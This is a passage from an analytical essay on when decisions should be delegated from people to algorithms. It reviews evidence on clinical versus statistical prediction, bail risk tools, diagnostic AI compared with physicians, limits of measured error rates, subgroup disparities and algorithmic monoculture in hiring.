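If this is right, the most complex cases may be easier to automate than moderately unusual ones, contrary to the common view that people have the advantage in complex work. Better prediction could also create more work for people, because the system would recognise more kinds of case that need judgement. But the bank can study its staff's decisions about hospital deposits and turn them into a rule, which would move these cases into the first group. The basic model excludes this by assuming that the decider cannot use what it learned about payoffs in one decision to make the next.

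The model cannot be used to prove the fourth step, because one of its assumptions, stated in a footnote, is that only humans can exercise judgement. The reason given in 2019 was that, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments, an AI had no way to work out what a person values. This reason concerns the technology of the time, and it conflates the source of the weights with the work of finding them. A tremor would be a serious harm to the violinist because of the life she leads, but a machine could ask her what she does for a living and how much a tremor would matter.

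Asking the people affected is not enough when an error in one direction harms one person and an error in the other harms someone else. The defendant and a possible future victim may disagree sharply about how bad a needless detention is compared with a new crime, so somebody has to decide how to balance their interests. A legislature or a court could do this in advance, at least for the kinds of harm it has thought of, and a machine could then apply the result. The reply about undiscovered weights is therefore a good reason to be careful about automating varied and unfamiliar cases, but it does not rule out automation in general.

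### Facts, models and exceptions

The four-step argument is about harms, but people may also contribute in ways that have little to do with weighing them. The best-known example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical with statistical prediction in the 1950s. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however reliable it has been. Even a well-made formula can leave out broken legs, because they are so rare that they hardly affect the past data, but in this case the broken leg matters more than everything the formula takes into account.

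A machine can use such a fact if it receives it. Designers can add a field for injuries, and a system that reads free text can pick up facts that have no field of their own. People do not need a complete list of the events that might keep a professor at home. They recognise that a broken leg matters when they hear about it, and a machine with enough general knowledge could in principle do the same. Often the person's advantage is having information that the machine does not receive. For example, a lawyer may tell the judge that the defendant has just lost his home, which is not among the scoring tool's inputs. But a judge who is free to consider any fact may also act on facts that look important but are not, so experiments are needed to test whether people's corrections improve on a formula.

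People can also notice that a model no longer fits, even when nothing about the person in the case is unusual. Suppose a court starts to let defendants appear by video link, and fewer of them miss their hearings. Their files look the same as before, but the tool's estimates of the probability that they will miss a hearing are now too high. A clerk who read the announcement of the change has reason to doubt the scores from the first day.

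A machine can do some of this checking. It can flag a defendant whose age or record is far outside the range of past cases, and it can compare its predictions with what happens. If it predicts 100 missed hearings in a month among released defendants and there are only 60, something has probably changed. But by then the court will have made a month of decisions, and the comparison leaves out detained defendants. To detect the problem as early as the clerk, the machine would have to receive the announcement and infer its effect on the scores. This is possible in principle, but not for a tool that receives only defendants' files.

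A person may also accept the facts, the model and the weights and still decline to apply a rule. Suppose a court's rules count every missed hearing as a failure to appear, and a man missed his because he was giving evidence in another courtroom in the same building. The rule as written covers his case, but its purpose is to identify people who avoid court, which he was not doing. A judge who treats the rule as open to exception will disregard the missed hearing.

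The court could add an exception for witnesses, which a machine could easily apply. To handle exceptions that nobody has listed, the machine would need to work out the rule's purpose and whether applying the rule in this case would serve it. It could in principle do this too, and the court could test it by comparing its proposed exceptions with those of experienced judges. But letting a machine decide when a rule should not apply delegates more than letting it apply the rule. Even if a court were satisfied that the machine finds good exceptions, it might still want the power to grant them to stay with someone who can be held accountable for using that power.

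## Whether people or formal rules make fewer errors

Keeping the power to make exceptions in human hands has a price if people make more mistakes overall than a machine would. The main argument for delegation starts from that price:

1. Somebody or something has to decide, and will sometimes be wrong.
2. For some decisions, an automated system has a lower expected loss than the people who now make them, and the institution knows what that loss is.
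3. An institution should use the process with the lowest expected loss.
4. Therefore the institution should delegate those decisions to the system.

Refusing to decide also risks error. A judge who postpones a hearing because the file has too little information keeps the arrested person in jail in the meantime, which may be a mistake. Whether an institution ought to choose purely by expected loss is a moral question. A loss measured on old cases also may not hold for new ones. But researchers can test whether formal systems do better than people on the same cases, and psychologists have done so since at least the 1940s. Many of these studies count errors without weighing the harm they do.

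### Clinicians against formulas

Paul Meehl's broken-leg example shows how a person can beat a formula in a single case. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he asked which does better over many cases. He compared two ways of combining information that has already been gathered. In clinical prediction, a person combines the facts in their head. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them, so the same facts always give the same answer. Those facts can include human judgments, such as a psychiatrist's rating of how anxious a patient seems.

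Paul Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better. In one study, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted first-year students' grades after interviewing them and seeing a range of test results. The formula used only each student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test, yet it predicted the men's grades somewhat better than the counsellors did and the women's about equally well.

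Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*. They looked for studies in English that predicted human health or behaviour by both human judgement and a mechanical method, and that checked both kinds of prediction against the facts. Mechanical methods included statistical formulas, simple tallies, actuarial tables and computer programs. They excluded predictions about things like horse races and the weather, and found 136 studies.

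Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how Grove and colleagues did the analysis, it was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In roughly half the studies, neither was substantially more accurate. The average advantage of mechanical prediction held for different kinds of task and for both experienced and inexperienced clinicians. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. When they were more accurate than the formula, they had usually seen information that it lacked.

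This is good evidence that expertise alone does not make a person better than a formula at combining facts. It is weaker evidence for the second step of the argument for delegation. When the two perform equally well, the formula may be preferable because it is cheaper, but not because it does less harm. The studies also covered only outcomes that somebody could define, record and check, which leaves out many decisions made under deep uncertainty. And a hospital cannot tell from an average over 136 studies whether the particular tool it is considering buying is better than its own doctors.

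### Inconsistent judges

A simple formula can make fewer errors than an expert partly because the expert does not always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a group of defendants each have a 20% risk of missing court, and the court detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 28%. A judge estimates their risk at 10% half the time and 30% the other half, and a formula always estimates 25%. The judge's estimates are unbiased because they average 20%, but each is off by ten points. The formula's estimate is biased but off by only five. The judge wrongly detains half of these defendants, while the formula releases them all.

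Statisticians express this by splitting the average squared error of an estimate into two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance.

The judge's average error is zero and her variance is 100, so her average squared error is 100. The formula's average error is five and its variance is zero, so its average squared error is 25. But consistency does not always help. If the threshold were 22%, the formula would wrongly detain every one of these defendants, and the judge would still detain only half.

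Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though the courts assigned cases at random. Random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of cases over time, so large differences in their decisions must come mostly from the judges. Individual judges are also inconsistent. Some research finds that deciding one case one way makes a judge more likely to decide the next case the other way, as if the judge expected the right answers to alternate. Tiredness and a defendant's demeanour may also affect decisions.

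Some of the variation between judges reflects different values rather than mistakes, since two judges who agree about a defendant's risk may still weigh the possible harms differently. A formula removes this variation too, but only because somebody has chosen one weighting of those harms for the whole court.

Judges may also use less of the evidence than they believe. In an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule with only two factors best accounted for the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. If a judge's decisions come close to a two-factor rule, a nine-factor formula does not have to be very sophisticated to do about as well.

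### The outcomes nobody sees

These comparisons are hard to extend to real bail decisions, because court records show what judges decided but show what defendants did next only if the judge released them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A "label" is the recorded outcome that an algorithm learns from and that researchers use to score it, and the judges' own decisions determine which cases have one.

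An algorithm can look better than it is when outcomes are recorded only for the defendants a judge released. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical files. She releases 60 because their families have come to court and promise to bring them back, and six of the 60 miss their hearings. She detains the other 40, of whom 12 would have missed theirs. An algorithm trained only on the files and the recorded outcomes would estimate a 10% risk for all such defendants. That estimate is too low for the whole group because the judge used information about the families that isn't in the files. If the algorithm released all 100, it would predict 10 missed hearings, but there would be 18.

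If the judge had detained the 40 for an irrelevant reason, such as their clothes, those defendants would have resembled the 60, and the estimate of 10% would have been about right. The files do not show which of these happened, so researchers cannot assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addressed the problem using several hundred thousand bail cases from New York City. Its algorithm mainly predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. It used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Studying bail decisions also helped with a second difficulty, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain. A judge who jails a low-risk person after a trial may be punishing him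 or deterring others, and a comparison based on risk alone would wrongly count this as a bad prediction. The law allowed the bail judges to consider only a narrow set of risks, so other aims should have affected their decisions less.

To deal with the missing outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that chance determined which judge heard a case and that some judges released many more people than others. In an invented example, two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 72 miss court. The algorithm then selects the 100 it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 900 to detain. If 40 of those 100 missed court, then 50 of the remaining 800 did. The algorithm's choices therefore lead to 50 missed hearings, compared with 72 for the strict judge at the same release rate.

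The algorithm detains only people whom the lenient judge released, so their behavior after release is known. The method can test whether an algorithm would choose better when detaining more people than the lenient judge did, but it cannot test what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even that judge detained. For those people, Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations under different assumptions about how much the judges had responded to facts missing from the files.

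"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that using an algorithm to decide bail could cut crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court. A court could not get both reductions in full, and would have to choose how much of the gain to take as fewer missed hearings and how much as fewer people in jail. Both figures come from simulations, in which no judge or defendant could react to the new system. In those simulations, the algorithm could also reduce racial disparities while achieving these gains.

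The study contains some direct evidence of human error. The judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated as riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous. Stricter judges also drew their extra detentions from across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating them on the riskiest defendants.

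Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what the judges would decide, instead of what defendants would do. This model did better at reducing crime than the judges did. It had learned their habits, including bad ones, so the judges' inconsistency probably explains much of the difference. The model always gives the same answer for the same file, and it cannot respond to a defendant's demeanour.

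Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing those judges' decisions with an algorithm's where the mistakes occurred was better than leaving every decision to people. Whether replacing every decision was better depended on how one weighed the two kinds of error. The New York data therefore support delegating some bail decisions more strongly than delegating all of them.

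### A randomised trial in Dane County

The trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a much less favourable result for the algorithm. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge decided 943 cases without the score and 948 with it. The judge could either require cash bail, which the arrested person had to deposit to leave jail, or accept a signature bond, which required no deposit. In the main analysis, a false positive is cash bail for a person who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for a person who then committed a new crime.

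Because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a score, the researchers could compare the judge's errors in the two groups despite the missing outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases and, because assignment was random, about the same number of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these people without the score and to 620 with it, the score has prevented about 20 false positives, even though the total number of such people is unknown. Researchers can observe the 600 and the 620 because the judge released those people and they committed no new crime.

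In the actual data, the score made no statistically significant difference to the judge's false positives, false negatives or total errors. The judge did take the score into account, agreeing with its recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the score was visible and 69.9% when it was not.

The argument for delegation depends more on how the score would do alone. The trial had no group in which the score decided, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the score could have had. A rough version of the reasoning uses only the 943 cases decided without the score. In 195 of them, the judge accepted a signature bond where the score would have recommended cash bail. The court could see how these people behaved. If a quarter of them committed a new crime, as in the data overall, the judge was wrong about roughly 50 people and the score would have been wrong about the other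 145.

In 89 other cases, the judge required cash bail but the score would have recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved on a signature bond, so the table shows the two extremes.

| Errors in the 284 cases of disagreement | Judge | Score alone |
|---|---|---|
| If none of the 89 would have committed a new crime | 50 + 89 = 139 | 145 + 0 = 145 |
| If all of the 89 would have committed a new crime | 50 + 0 = 50 | 145 + 89 = 234 |

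On these figures, the score alone makes between 6 and 184 more errors than the judge. A difference of six in 943 cases could easily be due to chance. The difference in false positives is clearer, since even in the first row, the best case for the score, it has 145 and the judge has 89.

The full analysis, which uses the recorded outcomes and both groups, has the same pattern. The score alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. The score's total errors were significantly higher than the judge's for non-white arrestees but not for the whole sample. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore rely mainly on false positives when they conclude that replacing the judge with the score gives "worse classification performance". A preprint with the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024),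 also covers new violent crimes, which occurred in only 5% of cases. For these crimes, the score alone made significantly more total errors, which is unsurprising because it recommended cash bail for more than a third of people.

How far this counts against the score depends on how bad each kind of error is considered to be. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly better than the score if a needless cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone on a signature bond. By the threshold formula, a person who used a ratio of 1.78 would require cash bail only if the chance of a new crime was above 64%. Many people would think a new crime is worse than a needless cash bail, and for them the trial does not settle whether the judge or the score does less harm. But the researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured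 the score.

The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, by giving it the same facts about each person that the score used. It too was harsher than the judge, with substantially more false positives in every group they examined. They tested only one prompt and one model, which newer models now outperform.

All these results are provisional. They cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues ask readers to treat them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

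### Why the two studies disagree

The New York and Dane County results do not contradict each other, because they compare different things.

| | New York City | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Boosted trees trained on local cases | Scores from nine factors, combined by a fixed formula |
| Main outcome | Failure to appear | New crime |
| Decision | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
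| Severity of the algorithm | Adjusted to match the judges on detention or on crime | Fixed, and harsher than the judge |
| Evidence | Simulation from past decisions | Random provision of the score, with bounds for the score alone |

The difference in severity probably matters. Kleinberg and colleagues asked which people a court should detain if it detained the same number as before. But in the Dane County cases that the judge decided without seeing the score, the score recommended cash bail in 36.5% and the judge required it in 25.2%. That alone would tend to give the score more false positives. The trial did not test whether the judge would still do better if the county raised the cut-off until the score recommended cash bail as rarely as the judge required it. It tested the recommendations as they stood, which are what a county would get if it handed over the decision without changing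 the cut-off.

The algorithms also differ in how closely they fit the local data. The designers of the Public Safety Assessment appear to have estimated the weights of its factors statistically and then rounded them to make scoring easier, which loses some information. This loss may not matter much, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, perhaps because the tools have so few facts to work with.

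Whether an algorithm makes fewer errors also depends on which people it is compared with. It could make fewer than the average judge in New York but more than a careful judge in Wisconsin. If only some New York judges make systematic mistakes, as Rambachan's estimate allows, a court gains most by replacing those judges' decisions and may gain nothing by replacing the other judges' decisions.

Test conditions also affect how people compare with formal rules. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) describes an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who asked 400 people recruited online to predict whether real defendants would commit another crime within two years. Each person read 50 short descriptions. Their predictions were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use. But the participants learned immediately after each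 prediction whether it was correct, which judges do not. In later studies without this feedback, people did considerably worse. The descriptions also contained only relevant facts in a fixed format, whereas a judge has to pick the relevant facts out of police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's behaviour in court.

The second step of the argument for delegation is therefore true of some systems and some people, but a court cannot assume it is true of its own judges and the tool it plans to use. To find out, the court would have to compare the two, with the tool set at the planned cut-off.

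### AI models and physicians

Comparisons are often easier in medicine, because later tests or the course of the illness may reveal the correct diagnosis whatever the doctor first thought. Language models have far outperformed doctors in some studies, though many studies of these models use written cases.

Microsoft researchers reported one of the largest gaps in accuracy between physicians and an automated system in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the doctor or the AI starts with a short description and must request further facts and tests. Their system, built on OpenAI's o3 model, reached the right diagnosis in about 80% of cases, and in 85.5% when cost was not a constraint. The 21 experienced physicians tested averaged 20%. The cases came from real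 patients, but the journal had picked them because they were unusually instructive. The physicians also could not search the internet or consult colleagues, which they would do in practice with a puzzling patient.

In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues at Google compared their AMIE system with 20 primary care physicians in 159 invented scenarios. Actors played the patients and communicated by text. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures of quality. The text format put the physicians at a disadvantage because they usually see and examine their patients.

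Evidence from ordinary patients is more useful to a hospital. Brodeur and colleagues added some to the 2025 version of their preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. They gave a model from OpenAI's o1 series and two senior physicians the records of fewer than 80 patients from a Boston emergency department, and asked for a diagnosis at three stages of care. At the first stage, just after a nurse had assessed the patient, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about half for the two physicians. The physicians were giving second opinions from the records and did not meet the patients, so the study is weak evidence about what a doctor at the bedside would have noticed.

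A broader review by Takita and colleagues (2025) combined 83 studies of generative AI in diagnosis and found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the models and physicians, though expert physicians did significantly better than the models. The studies ran only to mid-2024, so most of the models in them were weaker than o1 or o3, and the review is a poor guide to current systems.

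Even if a doctor or an automated system always named the most likely illness, that would not show that it had the lower expected loss, because a less likely illness may be far more harmful to miss. To compare losses, researchers have to look at what each recommends doing.

Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) compared an AI system's recommendations with physicians' decisions in 461 real visits to an online urgent care service run by Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. The system questioned each patient by text and suggested a diagnosis and treatment, and a physician then saw the patient by video and made the decision. Experts who reviewed the records rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations and 67.1% of the physicians' decisions as optimal. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions as potentially harmful. The system made recommendations only when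 it was confident enough, so the figures exclude the cases in which it was least confident. The physicians could also have read its suggestions before deciding. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health, which makes the system, paid for the study. The ratings are also opinions about the quality of the advice and do not show whether patients who followed it would have recovered sooner.

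## What a measured error rate leaves out

The argument for delegation depends on an institution knowing how often its system goes wrong. In the study of online urgent care at Cedars-Sinai, reviewers rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations as potentially harmful, or about 13 of 461. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1.7% to 4.8%. A larger study would narrow that range, but even a precise overall rate can differ from the risk for the next patient.

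### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system decides n cases and gets every one right. If its true error rate is p, each decision has a probability of 1 − p of being right, and the probability of n right decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming that the cases are independent. By the usual convention, a value of p is implausible if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest plausible p therefore solves

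(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

A system that has made 300 decisions without an error could still have a true error rate of about 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would require 30,000 decisions without an error.

Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. It gives an upper limit, not an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using it to assign a frequency can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The rule also applies to each subgroup separately. If a system makes no errors on 3,000 patients, the overall limit is 0.1%, but if only 40 of them were pregnant, the limit for pregnant patients is 7.5%.

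A measured error rate also depends on whether anyone looked for the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers checked. If a hospital discovers only half of a system's mistakes, perhaps because the other affected patients seek help elsewhere, the upper limit on the error rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

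The same arithmetic applies to people, who often have shorter records. A doctor who has treated 40 patients with a rare disease and made no mistakes could also have an error rate of 7.5%. A hospital can test a machine on thousands of old cases before using it on patients, but it can't do this with a doctor, so small samples are often a bigger obstacle to judging the doctor than to judging the machine. Such testing works only if the records contain the right answers, and bail records don't contain them for detained defendants.

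### The same tool in a different population

At Setting 1, the clinic's test in the earlier example has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. When 5% of the people tested are ill, 450 of its 1,400 alarms (32%) are correct. When only 1% are ill, 90 of its 1,080 alarms (8%) are.

The overall error rate is 10% in both populations. A clinic that monitored only this rate would see no change, even if the share of alarms that correctly signaled an illness fell from one in three to one in twelve.

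Elkan's correction deals with this if the clinic knows the new prevalence and ill people still resemble the ill people in the old data. It could not have corrected Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu activity from internet searches. The engineers had compared 50 million search terms with official figures and picked the 45 that matched best. According to *Social media*, an article on tracking outbreaks, early reports put the model's accuracy at 97%.

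*Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) describes how Google's model for estimating flu from searches failed. The model had learned that flu is common in winter and rare in summer, so when swine flu struck in the spring of 2009, its estimates were too low for months. The engineers increased the number of variables to about 160, but the new version overestimated flu-related doctor visits in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. One explanation is that news about flu led more people to search for it. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. The link between searches and illness had changed, and nobody could correct for the new prevalence in advance, because that was what the model was supposed to estimate.

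A tool is also used on different patients when another hospital buys it. Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, supplies a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* summarises outside tests of the first version, in which the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The new version did better than the old one in all four systems. For each system, the researchers found the cut-off at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

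| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Correct alarms | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Michigan had the lowest share of correct alarms because the model flagged many more of its patients who did not have sepsis. If the hospitals had differed only in how common sepsis was, MetroHealth would have had the lowest share, because sepsis was rarest there. Wong and colleagues suggest that patients at specialist centres such as Michigan are more complicated, and that sepsis that starts in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis present on arrival. A hospital therefore cannot work out its own share of correct alarms by combining another hospital's sensitivity and specificity with its own number of cases.

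The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the remaining 69.9%, it caught only about 42% of all cases.

Using the model may have inflated its measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm could prompt those orders. They think this effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years. The definition also excludes cases that staff never treated, so the study cannot measure how often doctors miss sepsis altogether. In the typical case the model caught, the alarm came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first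 sign that staff suspected sepsis, depending on the hospital.

Doctors also keep their habits when they change workplaces. A doctor who has worked where 5% of patients have a certain disease may suspect it too often where only 1% have it. A colleague can warn her about the difference, but someone would have to measure her decisions to know whether she adjusts enough.

### Groups behind an average

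Suppose a tool is wrong about 500 of 10,000 patients, an error rate of 5%. If 200 of the patients have a rare condition and the tool is wrong about 100 of them, its error rate is 50% for people with the condition and about 4% for everyone else. A doctor who knows that her patient has the condition needs the 50% figure, which she can't work out from the overall rate. Reporting a separate rate for every small group would not fully solve the problem, because a rate based on fewer cases is less certain.

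*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports a hidden difference of this kind at pymetrics, whose models score job applicants on how they play online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The second figure is 90% of the first, above the 80% level that American regulators use as a warning sign. But in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants fell below 80% by more than chance would explain. Those positions received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. These figures are differences in who gets a recommendation, not error rates, because the study did not test who would have done the job well.

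Employers' decisions can vary in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The two studies used different measures, so they do not show whether the algorithms were fairer than the employers. In both, the overall figure alone would have given an applicant a poor idea of what to expect from a particular position.

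### When everyone makes the same mistake

An applicant wrongly turned down by one employer can usually try another. Suppose 10,000 suitable people each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a particular person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model with the same cut-off, they refuse the same 1,000 people. In both cases, each employer's error rate is 10% and the wrong refusals total 10,000, so no employer could detect the difference by checking its own decisions.

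The pymetrics data show a milder version of this. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each position had rejected applicants independently at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have received no recommendation, but 10% received none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received none, compared with about one in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues, using each position's own rejection rate, also found more people with no recommendation than chance would produce. Many positions shared a model, since there were only 555 models for the 1,746 positions. Even different models drew on largely the same games, and the company reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

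When Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant received recommendations from at least 52 of the models. But applicants would each have had to apply to 25 positions similar to those they had chosen for 99.9% of them to get at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

Some of this agreement may be justified, because a person who is unsuited to one job may be unsuited to similar ones. Bommasani and colleagues point out that rejections in Kline's experiment matched what independent decisions would produce. This is weaker evidence about human employers than it seems, because Kline and colleagues had made the applications about equally attractive, which gave employers little reason to agree, and some of the companies probably used algorithms too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)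 separates shared mistakes from shared accuracy by counting how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

Employers' mistakes can overlap even when they use different models. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesises that outcomes become more alike if systems share just some components, such as training data. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten language models, each from a different developer. They gave each model a job advertisement and asked which of two invented applicants to interview. Before the models received the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, 5.6% of applicants were rejected across the models. Afterwards the figure was 17.3%. It ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups, mainly because the models had become less favourable to older applicants.

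The same training also made the models better at matching applicants' skills and degrees to the job. An employer that checked only its own results might therefore see an improvement while more people were shut out everywhere. Bone and colleagues tested models small enough to run on a single chip, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm excludes more people from work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates end up without a job whether or not the firms use the same ranking. A candidate the first firm rejects may be the best one left when the second firm chooses. Even if the firms use different rankings, someone they all rank second can still end up without a job. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove in one algorithm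 than in the combined effect of many.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument works for jobs because the number of jobs is roughly fixed. It does not carry over to decisions made by applying a threshold, such as whether to treat a patient or release a defendant. When a hospital wrongly dismisses one patient's symptoms, no other patient gains a correct diagnosis, and a second hospital that uses the same model is likely to dismiss the symptoms too. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people would pass a fixed threshold somewhere if the algorithms differed, but they reject this as a description of hiring because it assumes that extra jobs would appear.

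Hedden and Raghavan also accept that different algorithms together can provide more information than one. If three independent reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but three copies of one model that always give the same answer are still wrong 10% of the time. Firms could keep this benefit by combining many algorithms into one, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) had already argued that a shared algorithm carries risks even when no sudden shock makes it fail.

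People's decisions are not fully independent either, since doctors may have learned from the same textbooks and employers may share the same prejudices. But the inconsistency that raises a judge's own error rate also makes the next judge less likely to repeat the same mistake.

### Unstable situations

Gigerenzer uses the failure of Google Flu Trends to support what he calls the stable-world principle. According to this principle, complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. In one of his examples, a parent knows that, among many hundreds of children, one has had an accident in the river and a dozen have fallen out of trees. Yesterday, a neighbour's child was eaten by a crocodile in the river. Swimming is still safer than climbing according to the long-run figures, but the parent has good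 reason to think the river has changed.

The flu data provided a test of whether recent information can be more useful than a long record. A very simple rule predicts that the share of doctor visits due to flu this week will be the same as in the most recent week with data. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the rule's average error was 9%, compared with 20% for Google Flu Trends, and the rule had a smaller error in every year.

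Other tests had more mixed results. In one that Gigerenzer describes, none of several more complex models beat the rule when predicting one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network was the most accurate at three or four weeks. In another, covering February 2021 to May 2022, when COVID-19 had disrupted the usual spread of flu, a simple smoothing method did best. Gigerenzer also cites a review of 97 studies in which complexity increased forecasting errors by 27% on average.

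All this is good evidence for simple methods in unstable situations, but it does little to show that people should decide. The rule that beat Google Flu Trends is an algorithm, and a machine can apply it without help. In Gigerenzer's example from the courts, researchers built a score from only two facts, the defendant's age and the number of earlier failures to appear. On data from 165,000 cases, the score predicted missed court dates as well as complex models that used 64 facts, and it outperformed professional judges. The engineers at Google were also experts dealing with an unexpected change, and they responded by making the model more complicated.

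Gigerenzer's evidence on flu comes mainly from models that use search counts or past case numbers. These models cannot use news reports of a new virus, but a language model with access to the news can. Forecasting tournaments, in which people and AI systems give probabilities for the same future events, can test whether this helps. However, the organisers must list the possible answers before anyone makes a forecast, and nobody can measure an error rate, for a machine or a person, on a kind of event that no one has thought of yet. Winning a tournament would therefore show that a system or person can handle ambiguity, but not that they can handle deep uncertainty.

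### Choices without an agreed right answer

For some decisions, people cannot agree even afterwards on what would count as an error. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) uses Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term "opting" for making a choice that changes the person who makes it, is hard or impossible to undo, and leaves her aware of the life she did not take. One of Ji's examples is a student who chooses to study computer science. A system might accurately estimate her chance of finding a job, but years in a profession may change what she cares about, and no estimate made beforehand can settle how she will then value the life she has.

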